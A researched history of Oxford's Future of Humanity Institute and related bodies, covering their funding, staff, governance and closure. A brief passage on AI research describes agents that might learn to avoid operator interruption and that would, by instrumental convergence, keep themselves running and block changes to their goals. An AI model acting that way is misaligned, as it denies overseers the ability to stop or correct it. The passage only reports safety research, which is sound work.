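# Oxford's existential-risk institutions and the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

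## What the Oxford institutions were and how agenda-setting can be measured

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) were research institutes at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects and which problems most deserve money and effort. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after nineteen years, and GPI at the end of July 2025, after seven. For much of that time, a small set of researchers, charities and donors around the two institutes did much of the thinking, hiring and convening in the field that studies human extinction and comparable disasters. The closures raise the question of who now decides what that field works on. Authority may have spread among more people who are independent of one another, the same network may still hold it at other institutions, or it may never have rested mainly in Oxford.

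### Terms and organisations

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore count, even if it killed no one. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity but left the rest able to rebuild would not. Researchers usually call that a global catastrophic risk, and research on the two kinds of risk overlaps heavily.

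Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and acts on the answer. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. It gives effective altruists an argument for putting existential risk first, since extinction would prevent all later generations from existing. But people can hold one of these commitments without the others. Many effective altruists give to global health or animal welfare, and a civil servant may work on pandemic defence only for the sake of people alive today. The number of effective altruists is therefore a poor estimate of how many people work on existential risk.

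Four organisations recur in this history. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 as a group of philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists. It had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the Covid-19 pandemic. GPI opened in 2018 and used philosophy, economics and psychology to study questions facing anyone who wants to do the most good. It also tried to interest other academics in this work, called global priorities research.

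The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is a charity that began in Oxford but was never a department of the university. It supports the effective altruism movement, mainly through conferences, local groups and an online forum. Open Philanthropy, an American funder backed by the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, became FHI's largest donor. It now operates as Coefficient Giving. The Oxford group consists of FHI, GPI and CEA, along with the charities and projects that shared their staff, funders or offices in the city.

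### How Oxford governs and pays for an institute

Oxford is a federation of self-governing colleges and a central university, and FHI and GPI belonged to the central university. It groups its departments, faculties and research centres into four divisions, including Humanities, according to the University of Oxford's *Organisational structure*. Both institutes were in the Faculty of Philosophy, which is part of the Humanities Division. Faculty boards report to an elected divisional board, and each division's full-time head has a seat on Council, the university's executive body. Congregation, a parliament of just over 5,000 academics, college heads and senior staff, ranks above Council, according to the University of Oxford's *Governance and finance*.

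Most decisions that affect an institute are made well below Congregation. The university devolves day-to-day finance and planning to the divisions. Under the University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 17 of 2002* (2002), the divisional boards also manage relations with outside funders and oversee fundraising in their subject area, within university policy. The faculty, one level down, holds the staff's contracts and approves new posts. The colleges have no part in this chain. They are legally independent, with their own statutes and endowments, and cannot renew a researcher's contract with a faculty, even though most of their fellows also hold university posts.

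FHI drew most of its early income from one Oxford body, the Oxford Martin School, while another, the Faculty of Philosophy, administered its posts. The School works across disciplines, faculties and colleges. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, FHI's final report, credits the institute's start to James Martin, who paid for it through what became the School. The School provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and a further £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014. Sandberg estimates that it supplied 60 per cent of FHI's funding up to 2016, with the rest split evenly between the reinsurer Amlin and private donors. Under its director Ian Goldin, the School wanted its institutes to show how their research could change policy.

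Most of FHI's researchers held contracts of two or three years. Sandberg, who worked at the institute from its early years until the end, defends the practice. He writes that dismissing staff is almost impossible at Oxford, so short contracts let FHI take chances on unusual candidates, and that it offered extensions to perhaps 30 per cent of them. But when all of an institute's staff are on fixed terms, its faculty can end it simply by not renewing their contracts, a drawback he does not spell out. This happened in FHI's last months. According to its closing statement, the faculty decided in late 2023 to let the remaining contracts lapse.

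The same division of powers applies to outside grants. An institute is not a legal person, so the funder's agreement is with the university. Under the University of Oxford's Financial Regulations, the Vice-Chancellor, the Registrar, the Chief Financial Officer and the Executive Director of Research Services may enter into research contracts. They may delegate this power, but no institute director has it by right. Research Services, a central office, drafts, negotiates and authorises every research contract, according to the university's *Setting up Research*. Council has amended the regulations often, most recently in August 2026, so details may have differed when FHI was open.

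Several further steps come between the award of a grant and the first payment. Three of Oxford's medical departments publish the steps they follow. The Faculty of Philosophy's procedure may differ, but it involves the same central offices.

1. Before applying, the researcher may need permission from the head of department or division. The local grants team helps to cost the project, and Research Services checks most applications (University of Oxford's *Grant Processes* covers this stage).
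2. After an award, the local team sends the papers to Research Services, which signs the acceptance letter if the funder wants one and negotiates any agreement.
3. The local team and the central accounts staff then set up a budget and an account code. Every order and payment form must carry that code, so nobody can spend the grant until it exists, as the University of Oxford's *Research Award Set Up* shows.
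4. To create a post, the department starts a recruitment request and identifies funding for the whole length of the appointment, a rule in the University of Oxford's *Managing Awarded Grants*.

Local administrators handle part of nearly every step, so a faculty can delay a grant without refusing it if it has too few people to process it. Sandberg says it took 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account within the faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. The episode became a joke at FHI, and a colleague named that amount of work "the Oxford". This is one party's anecdote about one grant and doesn't show how the faculty treated grants in general, but it fits the published procedure, in which approval is an early stage.

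### Four measures of agenda-setting

Agenda-setting means deciding which questions a field works on. Nobody holds that power by title, so it has to be inferred. In Sandberg's description of field-building, researchers persuade others that a topic deserves study, show that progress is possible, write research agendas, found organisations and, if all goes well, help to steer money and interest towards the topic. His list suggests looking at ideas, people and money. Venues matter too, because a new field depends heavily on who can meet whom.

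Influence over ideas can be measured by who coins a field's terms and who writes its research agendas, the documents that list its open questions. The Oxford institutes have an obvious claim to this kind of influence. GPI published agendas in philosophy, economics and psychology, and FHI's Allan Dafoe wrote one for the governance of artificial intelligence in 2018. The measure should count the questions researchers take up, whatever answers they reach. While on GPI's staff, David Thorstad wrote papers criticizing standard arguments for the overwhelming value of reducing existential risk, but he was still working on a question that the Oxford group helped to pose.

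Claims that FHI originated an idea need more care. FHI's closing statement listed existential risk, effective altruism, longtermism and AI alignment among the ideas it had helped to germinate. But Bostrom published his first paper on existential risk in 2002, three years before the institute existed, and Sandberg concedes that on many topics FHI was not the only early actor and that associates elsewhere often did most of the field-building. Sandberg had good reason to claim more for FHI, which makes his concession more credible.

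One measure of agenda-setting is who trains and appoints researchers. The body that formally makes an appointment may not be the one that shapes the choice. FHI ran its own recruitment, but Sandberg reports that in the early years outside faculty members sat on its appointment panels, which narrowed the choice of candidates. He adds that FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior people whose home discipline lay in another faculty. Philosophers who did not work in the field therefore had some of the power to appoint people in it.

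Funding can be measured by what an institution is granted or by what it is able to spend. Open Philanthropy granted FHI £13.3 million in 2018, but a large part of it went unspent. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity to process hires and the limits it imposed on hiring and fundraising from 2020 (the freeze). Counting only grants would therefore suggest a much larger gain in FHI's influence in 2018 than counting the money it could spend.

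Venues, meaning the offices, conferences and online forums where researchers meet, can depend on funders even when they look independent. Effective Ventures, the charity that had been CEA's legal home, owned Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that served the effective altruism movement as a conference centre. The charity's board decided to sell the house after input from the major donors, and the sale went through in November 2025, according to an update to the *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*.

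### What each outcome would look like

Dispersal means that more people, independent of one another, come to decide a field's research questions, appointments and funding. Relocation means that the same network still decides them, but from other places or organisations. The two can look alike from outside because both produce a longer list of institutions.

| Measure | Dispersal | Relocation | Authority never mainly in Oxford |
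|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Authors without ties to the Oxford group write influential agendas and raise new questions | Former Oxford staff write the agendas for new employers | The main terms and agendas already came from elsewhere before 2020 |
| People | Several unconnected panels train and appoint researchers | Oxford alumni sit on the new panels and recruit from the same pool | Most researchers trained and found posts without passing through Oxford |
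| Money | Several donors, each with its own decision-makers, pay a sizeable share | One donor still pays for most of the work, through new recipients | Donors elsewhere chose the priorities all along, and Oxford was one recipient |
| Venues | Hosts with no link to the group run the main meetings and forums | The same organisers and donors run them in other cities | The main meeting places were already outside Oxford |

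An invented example shows why the measures have to stay separate. Suppose a field has ten research posts, and one committee in Oxford fills them all with one donor's money. The committee dissolves, and five new committees in five cities fill two posts each with the same donor's money. The largest committee's share of appointments has fallen from 100 per cent to 20, but every post on nuclear war is still at risk if the donor loses interest in that subject, and all ten posts go if the donor leaves the field. If each committee had its own donor instead, one donor's departure would threaten only two posts, and a candidate rejected by one committee could try four others with different donors. Both arrangements spread authority on the people measure, but only the second does on the money measure.

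Whether the five committees with a shared donor count as independent depends on how closely the donor controls them. If it approves each appointment, they are branches of a single organisation. If it gives unrestricted money for several years, they have real discretion, at least until renewal. Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy's support for FHI as unrestricted and says it left the institute free to expand as it thought best. But he also calls the foundation aligned with FHI's mission, and a donor rarely needs to control people who already agree with it. Even committees with separate donors would not decide independently if the same two people sat on all of them. Shared training is a weaker tie, since alumni of one institute can and do disagree.

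A long list of successors therefore does little to show whether agenda-setting dispersed or relocated. When it closed, FHI claimed that AI laboratories, government agencies, non-profits and academic centres now pursue topics that were once marginal in a single philosophy department. That may well be true, but we would expect it both if agenda-setting had dispersed and if it had relocated, with the same few people advising these bodies and the same donor funding them.

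Testing whether authority ever lay mainly in Oxford requires evidence from before the closures. Haggstrom (2024), a Swedish academic and friend of Sandberg's, named institutes in Massachusetts, Stockholm and Cambridge among those that FHI had helped to inspire. At least two of them were at work long before FHI closed, so they cannot be a result of its closure. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge dates from 2012, and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts was already giving grants in 2015, when FHI's researchers received $1.8 million from it. Measured by funding, some decisions about Oxford's work were therefore already being made in America. The Cambridge centre is a more mixed case, because it had its own university and its own posts, but its founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been FHI's administrator.

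## From a three-year project to a group of organisations, 2003–2016

Nick Bostrom came to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in 2003 as a postdoctoral fellow. He had studied philosophy, physics, mathematical logic and computational neuroscience, and had taught at Yale. He was a transhumanist, who wanted people to use technology to extend their abilities and lifespans far beyond present limits, and in 1998 he had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. His work on disasters grew partly out of that commitment. According to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), by 2001 he was writing that nanotechnology and machine intelligence might keep humanity from ever reaching a transhuman future. The institute he founded in 2005 worked on both human enhancement and existential risk, and for the first few years its researchers spent most of their time on enhancement.

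### A small part of James Martin's gift

James Martin was a computer entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future. He had studied at Keble College, Oxford, had published more than 100 books and lived on his own island in Bermuda. In the early 2000s he was planning to pay for research at Oxford on the coming century. Julian Savulescu, an Oxford philosopher who shared Bostrom's interest in human enhancement, told Bostrom about the plan. Bostrom then took his case to the university's fundraising office.

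FHI's staff later told a livelier story, which Ough reports as institute lore. In it, the university seated Bostrom next to Martin at a donors' dinner, and Bostrom's talk of existential risk won Martin over. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point and that he no longer remembered which dinner took place when. Martin died in 2013, so nobody is likely to confirm what happened.

Martin made his gift in 2005, and the university used it to set up the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School. Accounts of the gift's size differ. The Independent reported £60 million that week, the Oxford Martin School has since described an endowment of $100 million (about £55 million at the time), and Ough puts the total at more than £70 million. The school's *Dr James Martin* calls the gift the largest in Oxford's history of more than 900 years.

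FHI received a small share of the School's money. *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, a notice from the European Union's research information service, CORDIS, describes the School as having £3 million a year to spend on a small central staff, about ten fellows and a group of research institutes. With one exception, the School funded its institutes for three years, on the basis of project outlines with clear objectives. FHI's initial three-year term was therefore normal for the School and not a sign of special doubt about Bostrom's idea. FHI received £1.3 million from the School up to 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year, which was about a fifteenth of the School's income if that income held steady.

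This paid for only three salaried researchers besides the director. One was Anders Sandberg, a Swede with a doctorate in computational neuroscience. Members of the faculty interviewed him in July 2005. He explained some neuroscience to them, mentioned that he could also design websites, and started work in January 2006. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists other early research fellows, including Rebecca Roache, who worked on the ethics of enhancement, and Rafaela Hillerbrand, who studied decisions under risk. FHI shared an office block, Littlegate House, with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which had opened in 2003. Sandberg writes that for a long time FHI "incubated inside and alongside" the centre.

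In the 1990s Bostrom and Sandberg both joined the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists. Another member, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, often corresponded with Bostrom. Several subjects that FHI later studied, including machine intelligence and the copying of human minds into computers, had a following before any Oxford department took them up, which supports the view that the field's ideas did not begin in Oxford. But FHI's salaries and Oxford address still made a difference. Yudkowsky had no university post, and Ough treats his later co-authorship with Bostrom as the point at which his ideas entered academic life.

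### Early research and the conditions on it

On its first web page, the Future of Humanity Institute announced four research programmes. One covered global catastrophic risks and another covered the long-run effects of radical technologies. The other two were about human enhancement. One of these covered ways to improve faculties such as thinking and mood, and the other covered the ethics of enhancement and public attitudes to it.

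The European Union paid for much of the work on enhancement through ENHANCE, a project that ran from 2006 to 2008. It examined the ethics of using medical technologies on healthy people. According to its CORDIS record, the project had a coordinator in Bristol and covered four areas: cognition, mood, physical performance in sport, and longer life. FHI and the Uehiro Centre together handled cognition. They had to produce "deliverables", outputs the funder had agreed in advance. Sandberg says FHI's researchers tried to supply these while protecting some time for the questions they cared about more.

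The best-known idea from this strand is the reversal test, which Bostrom published in 2006 with Toby Ord, a computer scientist who had become a philosopher. If someone objects to a safe drug that would make everyone somewhat more intelligent, Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would be better to make everyone somewhat less intelligent. If the objector says no, he must believe that any move away from today's level, up or down, would make things worse, and he should be able to explain why. If he can't, his objection probably comes from a preference for whatever already exists. The test shifts the burden of proof to the objector, but it doesn't prove that enhancement is a good idea, because he may have a real explanation, such as the expense or disruption of the change itself.

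FHI's researchers felt they had to write papers that ordinary academics would recognise, partly to satisfy funders and partly to fit in with the university. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books, a large number for so few people. Sandberg concedes that some of this research may have been done more for the grants than for the mission. He reprints an online comment in which a member of FHI complained that the shortage of private money forced staff to "chase academic funding pots", and feared that private donors would then hold the less relevant papers against the institute.

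Bostrom had promoted human enhancement since the 1990s and put it into two of his four founding programmes, so the European Union did not divert a group of extinction researchers into bioethics. But its grant probably led FHI to do more on enhancement and less on risk than it would have done with unrestricted funding.

The reason the work on enhancement ended is less clear. Sandberg says that by about 2010 the staff thought enhancement would matter less in the coming years than catastrophic risk or artificial intelligence. This is plausible, but the European money had also run out two years earlier, and it is unclear from his account how much each contributed. FHI did not drop enhancement for lack of citations. Its most cited article in 2011 was still a survey of methods for improving cognition, which Bostrom and Sandberg had published in 2009.

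### A blog, a conference and a book

Besides enhancement and risk, FHI was interested in how to think well about matters on which there is hardly any direct evidence. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, for example, studied reports that put the risk of a particle accelerator destroying the Earth at some tiny figure, and argued that such a figure is only as good as the calculation behind it. Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that their argument contains a mistake. If it does, the true risk could be one in ten thousand. This possibility adds one in ten million to the total risk, a hundred times the published figure. The remedy is to look for several independent arguments, because they are unlikely all to be wrong at once.

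Much of the discussion of method took place online. In November 2006 Robin Hanson, an American economist and a research associate of FHI, started *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about errors in reasoning, with support from the institute. Early contributors included Bostrom, Sandberg, Roache and Yudkowsky. On 1 January 2009 Bostrom used the blog to propose a way to act when one doesn't know which moral theory is right. In his "parliamentary model", each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, with more seats for the theories that seem more probable, and the delegates bargain over what to do.

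In February 2009 the discussion of rationality moved to a new forum, LessWrong, and *Overcoming Bias* became Hanson's personal blog. FHI was an early sponsor of LessWrong, and the forum was highly influential among FHI's researchers, but Timelines Wiki describes their direct contributions as minimal. Judging by where the discussion took place, Oxford had lost its central role in it within four years of FHI's founding, if it ever had one.

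FHI played a larger part in the academic side of the field. In July 2008 it held a four-day conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, which it said was meant to advance knowledge and raise academic interest in a neglected area. Artificial intelligence was one of several topics, and Yudkowsky was among the speakers. The participants also included Joseph Cirincione, president of a foundation that works against the spread of nuclear weapons; two founders of an organisation concerned with the dangers of nanotechnology; and Sir Crispin Tickell, who directed a programme on policy foresight at the Martin School.

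The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* records that the organisers asked those present to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100, and that the answers became FHI's first research report. The survey was informal and the respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe, so it shows what they believed but is weak evidence about the actual risks. A one-day workshop with Tickell's programme followed, and its report made recommendations to government.

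In the same year Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković. It contains chapters on asteroid impacts, nuclear war, biological weapons, climate change, totalitarianism, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. Specialists had already studied most of these separately, but the editors treated them as one subject so that readers could compare how likely each threat was and how it could be prevented.

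Sandberg calls the conference an important milestone in building an academic community. That seems right but incomplete, because several guests already ran organisations with their own programmes. FHI brought them together under a common heading but had no say over what they worked on afterwards.

### Funding to 2016

FHI's income for its first decade was small, and Sandberg gives most of the figures.

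| Source | Period | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, founding grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | Support for the institute |
| Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | Long-range technological change and its social effects |
| One private donor | Alongside the programme | £225,000 | Supplement to the same programme |
| Amlin, a reinsurer | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | Systemic risk in insurance |
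| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 | Donations |

These sums come to a little over £4 million, or less than £400,000 a year, and roughly fit Sandberg's split of 60 per cent from the School and 20 per cent each from Amlin and private donors. But the split omits the European Union's payments for ENHANCE and the Future of Life Institute's $1.8 million of 2015, worth about £1.2 million. Including that £1.2 million lowers the School's share to a little under half, so the 60 per cent figure is fair for the years before 2015 but too high for the whole period.

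The Oxford Martin School gives two dates for the end of its support. The School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* puts the end of direct funding at 2012, while its *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015. The future technology programme, which was a second and separate grant, may explain the difference.

The grant for this programme, which began in 2011, led to research that nobody had planned. Two of the programme's researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, developed a way to estimate which occupations computers might take over, and put 47 per cent of jobs in the United States at high risk. The figure became famous, and many people took it as a forecast that those jobs would disappear, although it only describes what the technology might make possible. Frey and Osborne's work continued at other Martin School programmes on employment and had little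 further connection with existential risk.

Amlin funded research on a narrower subject. Bostrom had advised the company's modelling division in 2010, and the University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life* says his advice impressed Amlin enough for it to pay for joint research. Insurers estimate their losses from hurricanes and earthquakes with complex computer models, and much of the industry uses the same few. If one of those models underestimates the risk from a certain kind of storm, every insurer that relies on it will charge too little to cover that risk, and they will all take heavy losses in the same year. Amlin wanted to know whether this could cause a crisis like that of 2007–2008. FHI's team studied the models and the habits of the people who use them, and in 2015 produced a scoring system for this kind of systemic risk.

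Sandberg believes the collaboration with Amlin was the first with industry in the history of Oxford philosophy. He admits it was not a natural fit for FHI, which later passed the research on to another Oxford institute. Still, Amlin supplied about a fifth of FHI's income, so part of its very small staff worked on insurance for three years.

Until 2014 FHI's main funder was the School, another part of the University of Oxford, which complicates the idea that donors elsewhere always set Oxford's priorities. Martin's fortune had paid for the School, and he took a personal interest in FHI's work, but the School's own rules and programmes determined what its institutes could apply for. In terms of funding, FHI was more of an Oxford institution in these lean years than at any later time.

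### The effective altruism charities

Effective altruism began in Oxford a few years after FHI, with some of the same people. Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher at All Souls College, influenced both. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the step from peace to the first war is a greater loss than the step from the first war to the second. Parfit thought the second step was much greater, because it would also prevent all later generations. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to treat extinction as a special kind of disaster, which was FHI's starting point.

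Parfit also had personal ties to the group. Sandberg and Bostrom both lodged in his house in FHI's early years, and Bostrom collected the rent from the other lodgers. Parfit was one of Ord's doctoral supervisors, which is stronger evidence of his influence than the lodging, since Ord made arguments about extinction and future generations a large part of his own work.

Ord's first cause, however, was global poverty. He had read the Australian philosopher Peter Singer's argument that if you would ruin your coat to save a child drowning in a pond, you should also give up the price of the coat to save a child far away. Ord pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance, and looked for the charities that would do most with it. He found that health programmes in poor countries differ enormously in what they achieve for the same money. If the best programme does a hundred times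 as much good per pound as the one a donor chooses, the donor loses 99 per cent of the good his gift could have done. The choice of charity therefore matters more than most increases in the size of the gift.

In 2009 Ord met Will Crouch, a graduate student with similar views who later changed his name to William MacAskill. They talked for five hours over coffee in a graveyard. Later that year they launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge 10 per cent of their income to charities they judge effective.

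MacAskill founded 80,000 Hours in 2011 with Benjamin Todd, then a student. It advises people on how to do good through their work and is named for the number of hours in a career, assuming 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Bostrom had already founded the Existential Risk Reduction Career Network, whose members shared job advice and judged careers by how far they would reduce existential risk.

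The two charities wanted a single legal body to hold them both. In late 2011 the people involved voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Until then they had no agreed word for what they were doing. "Effective altruism" soon became the name of the whole movement, including people in other countries who had come to similar views on their own, such as those at GiveWell, an American charity evaluator founded in 2007.

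FHI and CEA shared an office and later collaborated on the Global Priorities Project, which studied how governments should set priorities and handle unprecedented technological risks. A 2014 report on such risks had seven authors, including Bostrom, Ord, MacAskill and FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. That year Ord and Nick Beckstead, another philosopher, also wrote a chapter on existential risk for the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser. A later report, on diplomacy and existential risk, came out of a workshop with Finland's foreign ministry. The Global Priorities Project was separate from the Global Priorities Institute, although both worked on the same broad question.

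According to Sandberg, effective altruists took an interest in existential risk and the very long run from FHI, which in turn learned from them to choose topics more strictly, by asking what would go undone if its researchers did not do it. FHI had been close to this view from the start. On its founding web page, four years before Giving What We Can, it promised to look for "high-leverage points where a moderate investment of resources could bring enormous benefits".

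In 2014 Bostrom gave his best-known lecture to this audience at Good Done Right, a conference at All Souls. He spoke about crucial considerations, meaning facts or arguments that would change a person's whole plan if they knew them. Sandberg compares this to discovering that one has been holding a map upside down. The lecture challenged people who had built charities around comparing health programmes, because if the long-run future matters most, they may have been carefully ranking the wrong things. Many effective altruists rejected this conclusion and kept giving to global health. CEA and FHI were therefore close but did not share a single agenda, and outsiders could easily exaggerate how much they agreed.

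### The turn to artificial intelligence

Bostrom had written about machine intelligence since the 1990s. In a 1997 paper he estimated that computers powerful enough for human-level intelligence would first exist sometime between 2004 and 2024. But the subject became a core part of FHI's academic work only in about 2011. In 2009 Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in general, and its chapter on artificial intelligence kept growing. Controlling a machine far more intelligent than its makers turned out to be a larger problem than he had expected. He eventually dropped the rest of the book and turned the chapter into *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014.

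The institute changed as the manuscript developed. A study group on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can do the full range of things people can, discussed the drafts and wrote its own papers. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on the technical side of AI safety. In January 2011 it held its first conference on AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, and gave participants an early version of the book. One of the speakers was Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind, which Google later bought. A second conference followed in December 2012, alongside a meeting of researchers who were trying to build general AI. In 2013 FHI hosted another conference in Oxford, where the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the main lecture.

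Much of the book's argument rests on two claims from a paper Bostrom published in 2012. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a machine would not become kind simply by being very intelligent. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, because staying in operation, gaining resources and preventing changes to one's goal help with nearly any task. Bostrom had illustrated the danger in 2003 with a machine whose only aim is to produce paperclips. It does not hate people, but it converts the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories so that it can make more.

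If the two theses hold, an extremely capable machine with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous. The argument does not establish when anyone will build such a machine, or that engineers would fail to notice the fault in a weaker version. FHI surveyed experts about the timing, and Sandberg admits that the main finding was how little they agreed. Many AI researchers at the time also doubted that the subject could be studied scientifically. Partly in response, FHI's staff began to publish at AI conferences.

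*Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper that Armstrong wrote with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, addresses a problem with AI systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. If a human operator regularly interrupts such a system, it loses reward and may learn to avoid situations in which the operator can stop it. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning methods can be interrupted repeatedly without learning from the interruptions, and that others can be modified to do the same. The Future of Humanity Institute counted more than a hundred media articles about the paper. The result is much more modest than a way to control a superintelligence, but the aim was to produce something other researchers could check.

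A second university entered the field in 2012, when Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In its submission on philosophy to the national research assessment, the University of Oxford said that Bostrom's work had inspired the new centre, and noted that he was one of its external advisers. Oxford had an interest in claiming credit, because the submission was meant to show that its philosophy had effects outside academia. But one of the centre's founders, the astronomer Martin Rees, had published a book on threats to civilisation in 2003, before FHI existed. The other founders were the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who also visited FHI from time to time.

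*Superintelligence* became a bestseller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it in public, and Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risk from AI. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. New donations had begun by then. Musk donated to FHI, and Ough describes his gift as the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. The $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts was part of that charity's first round of grants.

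Musk's support for FHI and the $1.8 million are probably in large part the same money, because he had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015 and his money paid for most of that round. The charity already had ties to FHI. Its founders included Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, who had written a paper with Bostrom in 2005 on how likely a physics disaster was to destroy the Earth. Although the grant came from Massachusetts, which might suggest outside control of Oxford's agenda, it could equally be described as two friendly institutions sharing a donor.

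Other funders had no such ties. The European Research Council, which funds research across Europe on academic merit, awarded FHI €2 million to study how to take precautions when nobody can estimate the odds. In 2016 the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, provided £10 million for a centre on the future of intelligence, which Cambridge led and FHI joined. A research centre on AI strategy also opened that year.

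After the book, FHI's income was much larger and came from different sources. Until 2014 its largest funder had been an Oxford school with a fixed set of programmes. From 2015 donors and panels elsewhere, most of them interested in AI, made the important funding decisions. In 2017 Open Philanthropy made the first of its major grants to FHI, worth £1.6 million.

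## How much of the field Oxford directed at its height, 2017–2020

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant was for general support, so FHI could choose how to spend it, and part of the money went to a new AI governance team. Between then and the pandemic, the institute grew quickly to about 40 staff, started two schemes for training researchers, and got several governments to listen to its views. If Oxford ever directed research on existential risk, it did so in these years.

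### Money from San Francisco

In July 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger set of awards. Sandberg puts their value at £13.3 million and writes that the donation behind them was then the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. The funder's grant page, *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives a maximum of £13,428,434 over three years and an amount of $12,250,810, which is what Open Philanthropy had firmly committed when it last revised the amount in January 2021. The rest depended on FHI's success in hiring.

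At $1.30 to the pound, close to the mid-2018 rate, the ceiling was about $17.5 million. Open Philanthropy had committed about 70 per cent of it, or between £9 million and £10 million. The £128,000 difference between Sandberg's figure and the ceiling is minor and may come from one of the five revisions. But Sandberg's £13.3 million includes several million pounds that FHI could get only by recruiting, and FHI left much of the total unspent.

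Sandberg calls the foundation's money unrestricted. That fits the 2017 grant better than the 2018 awards, which Open Philanthropy divided among named purposes. The largest parts were for a training programme under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, and for attracting and keeping staff in AI governance and biosecurity (defence against dangerous pathogens). They also covered macrostrategy, FHI's term for the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term prospects.

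Open Philanthropy, a funder in San Francisco, therefore had some say in which of FHI's teams would grow. But Nick Beckstead, the officer who investigated the grant, had co-written reports for FHI four years earlier, including one with Sandberg on insurance models. It is hard to tell from outside whether the funder was steering the institute or a former colleague was backing the institute's own plans.

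FHI also received only a modest part of what Open Philanthropy gave away. By 1 December 2021, the foundation had given $196 million for work on the risks of AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for other projects on global catastrophic risks. These totals come from the foundation's database, as reported in *Democratising Risk* (2021), a critique of the field by Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre.

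FHI's grants of just over $14 million were about 4 per cent of the $332 million. If both of its large grants had paid their maximum amounts, the share would have been about 6 per cent. Some of the $332 million went to work with little bearing on existential risk, so FHI's share of the relevant money was higher, but it was clearly not the main recipient. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University in Washington, received $55 million to start up. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had once worked with FHI.

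### Recruits and students

FHI spent much of its new money on people. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program. Governance here means the laws, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI, not the technical work of making a system behave as its designers intend. The programme became FHI's largest team and could attract people with better-paid options. Carrick Flynn, who had a Yale law degree, came as a volunteer, started with the most basic office tasks and later wrote research with Dafoe.

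Two training schemes followed in 2018. FHI's job advertisements drew plenty of interest, but staff often found candidates too attached to a narrow topic and not interested enough in connecting it with other people's research. The Research Scholars Programme, led by Cotton-Barratt, therefore let promising young researchers spend two years at the institute. Open Philanthropy supported the programme with awards in 2018 and a further $3.1 million in 2021.

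The second scheme gave scholarships to Oxford students whose DPhils (doctorates) were on subjects close to FHI's. They came from nearly every academic division, with degrees in law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology, among others. The scholarships gave FHI a foothold in departments it could rarely hire from.

Most of FHI's recruits did not stay long. Sandberg estimates that the institute extended about 30 per cent of contracts. At that rate, a steady staff of 40 on three-year terms would lose about 28 people every three years. FHI therefore influenced the field partly through former staff, who took its questions to other employers, but it could not direct their work after they left.

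FHI recruited from a narrow pool, and Sandberg partly blames the university. He writes that FHI could hardly hire anyone without a conventional academic background, meaning mostly postdoctoral researchers from elite universities, and that this sometimes stopped it from appointing people from under-represented groups. He had an interest in shifting the blame, but his complaint is consistent with the faculty's role in appointments, which limited whom Bostrom and his colleagues could hire even at the height of their influence.

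### Rooms, visitors and conferences

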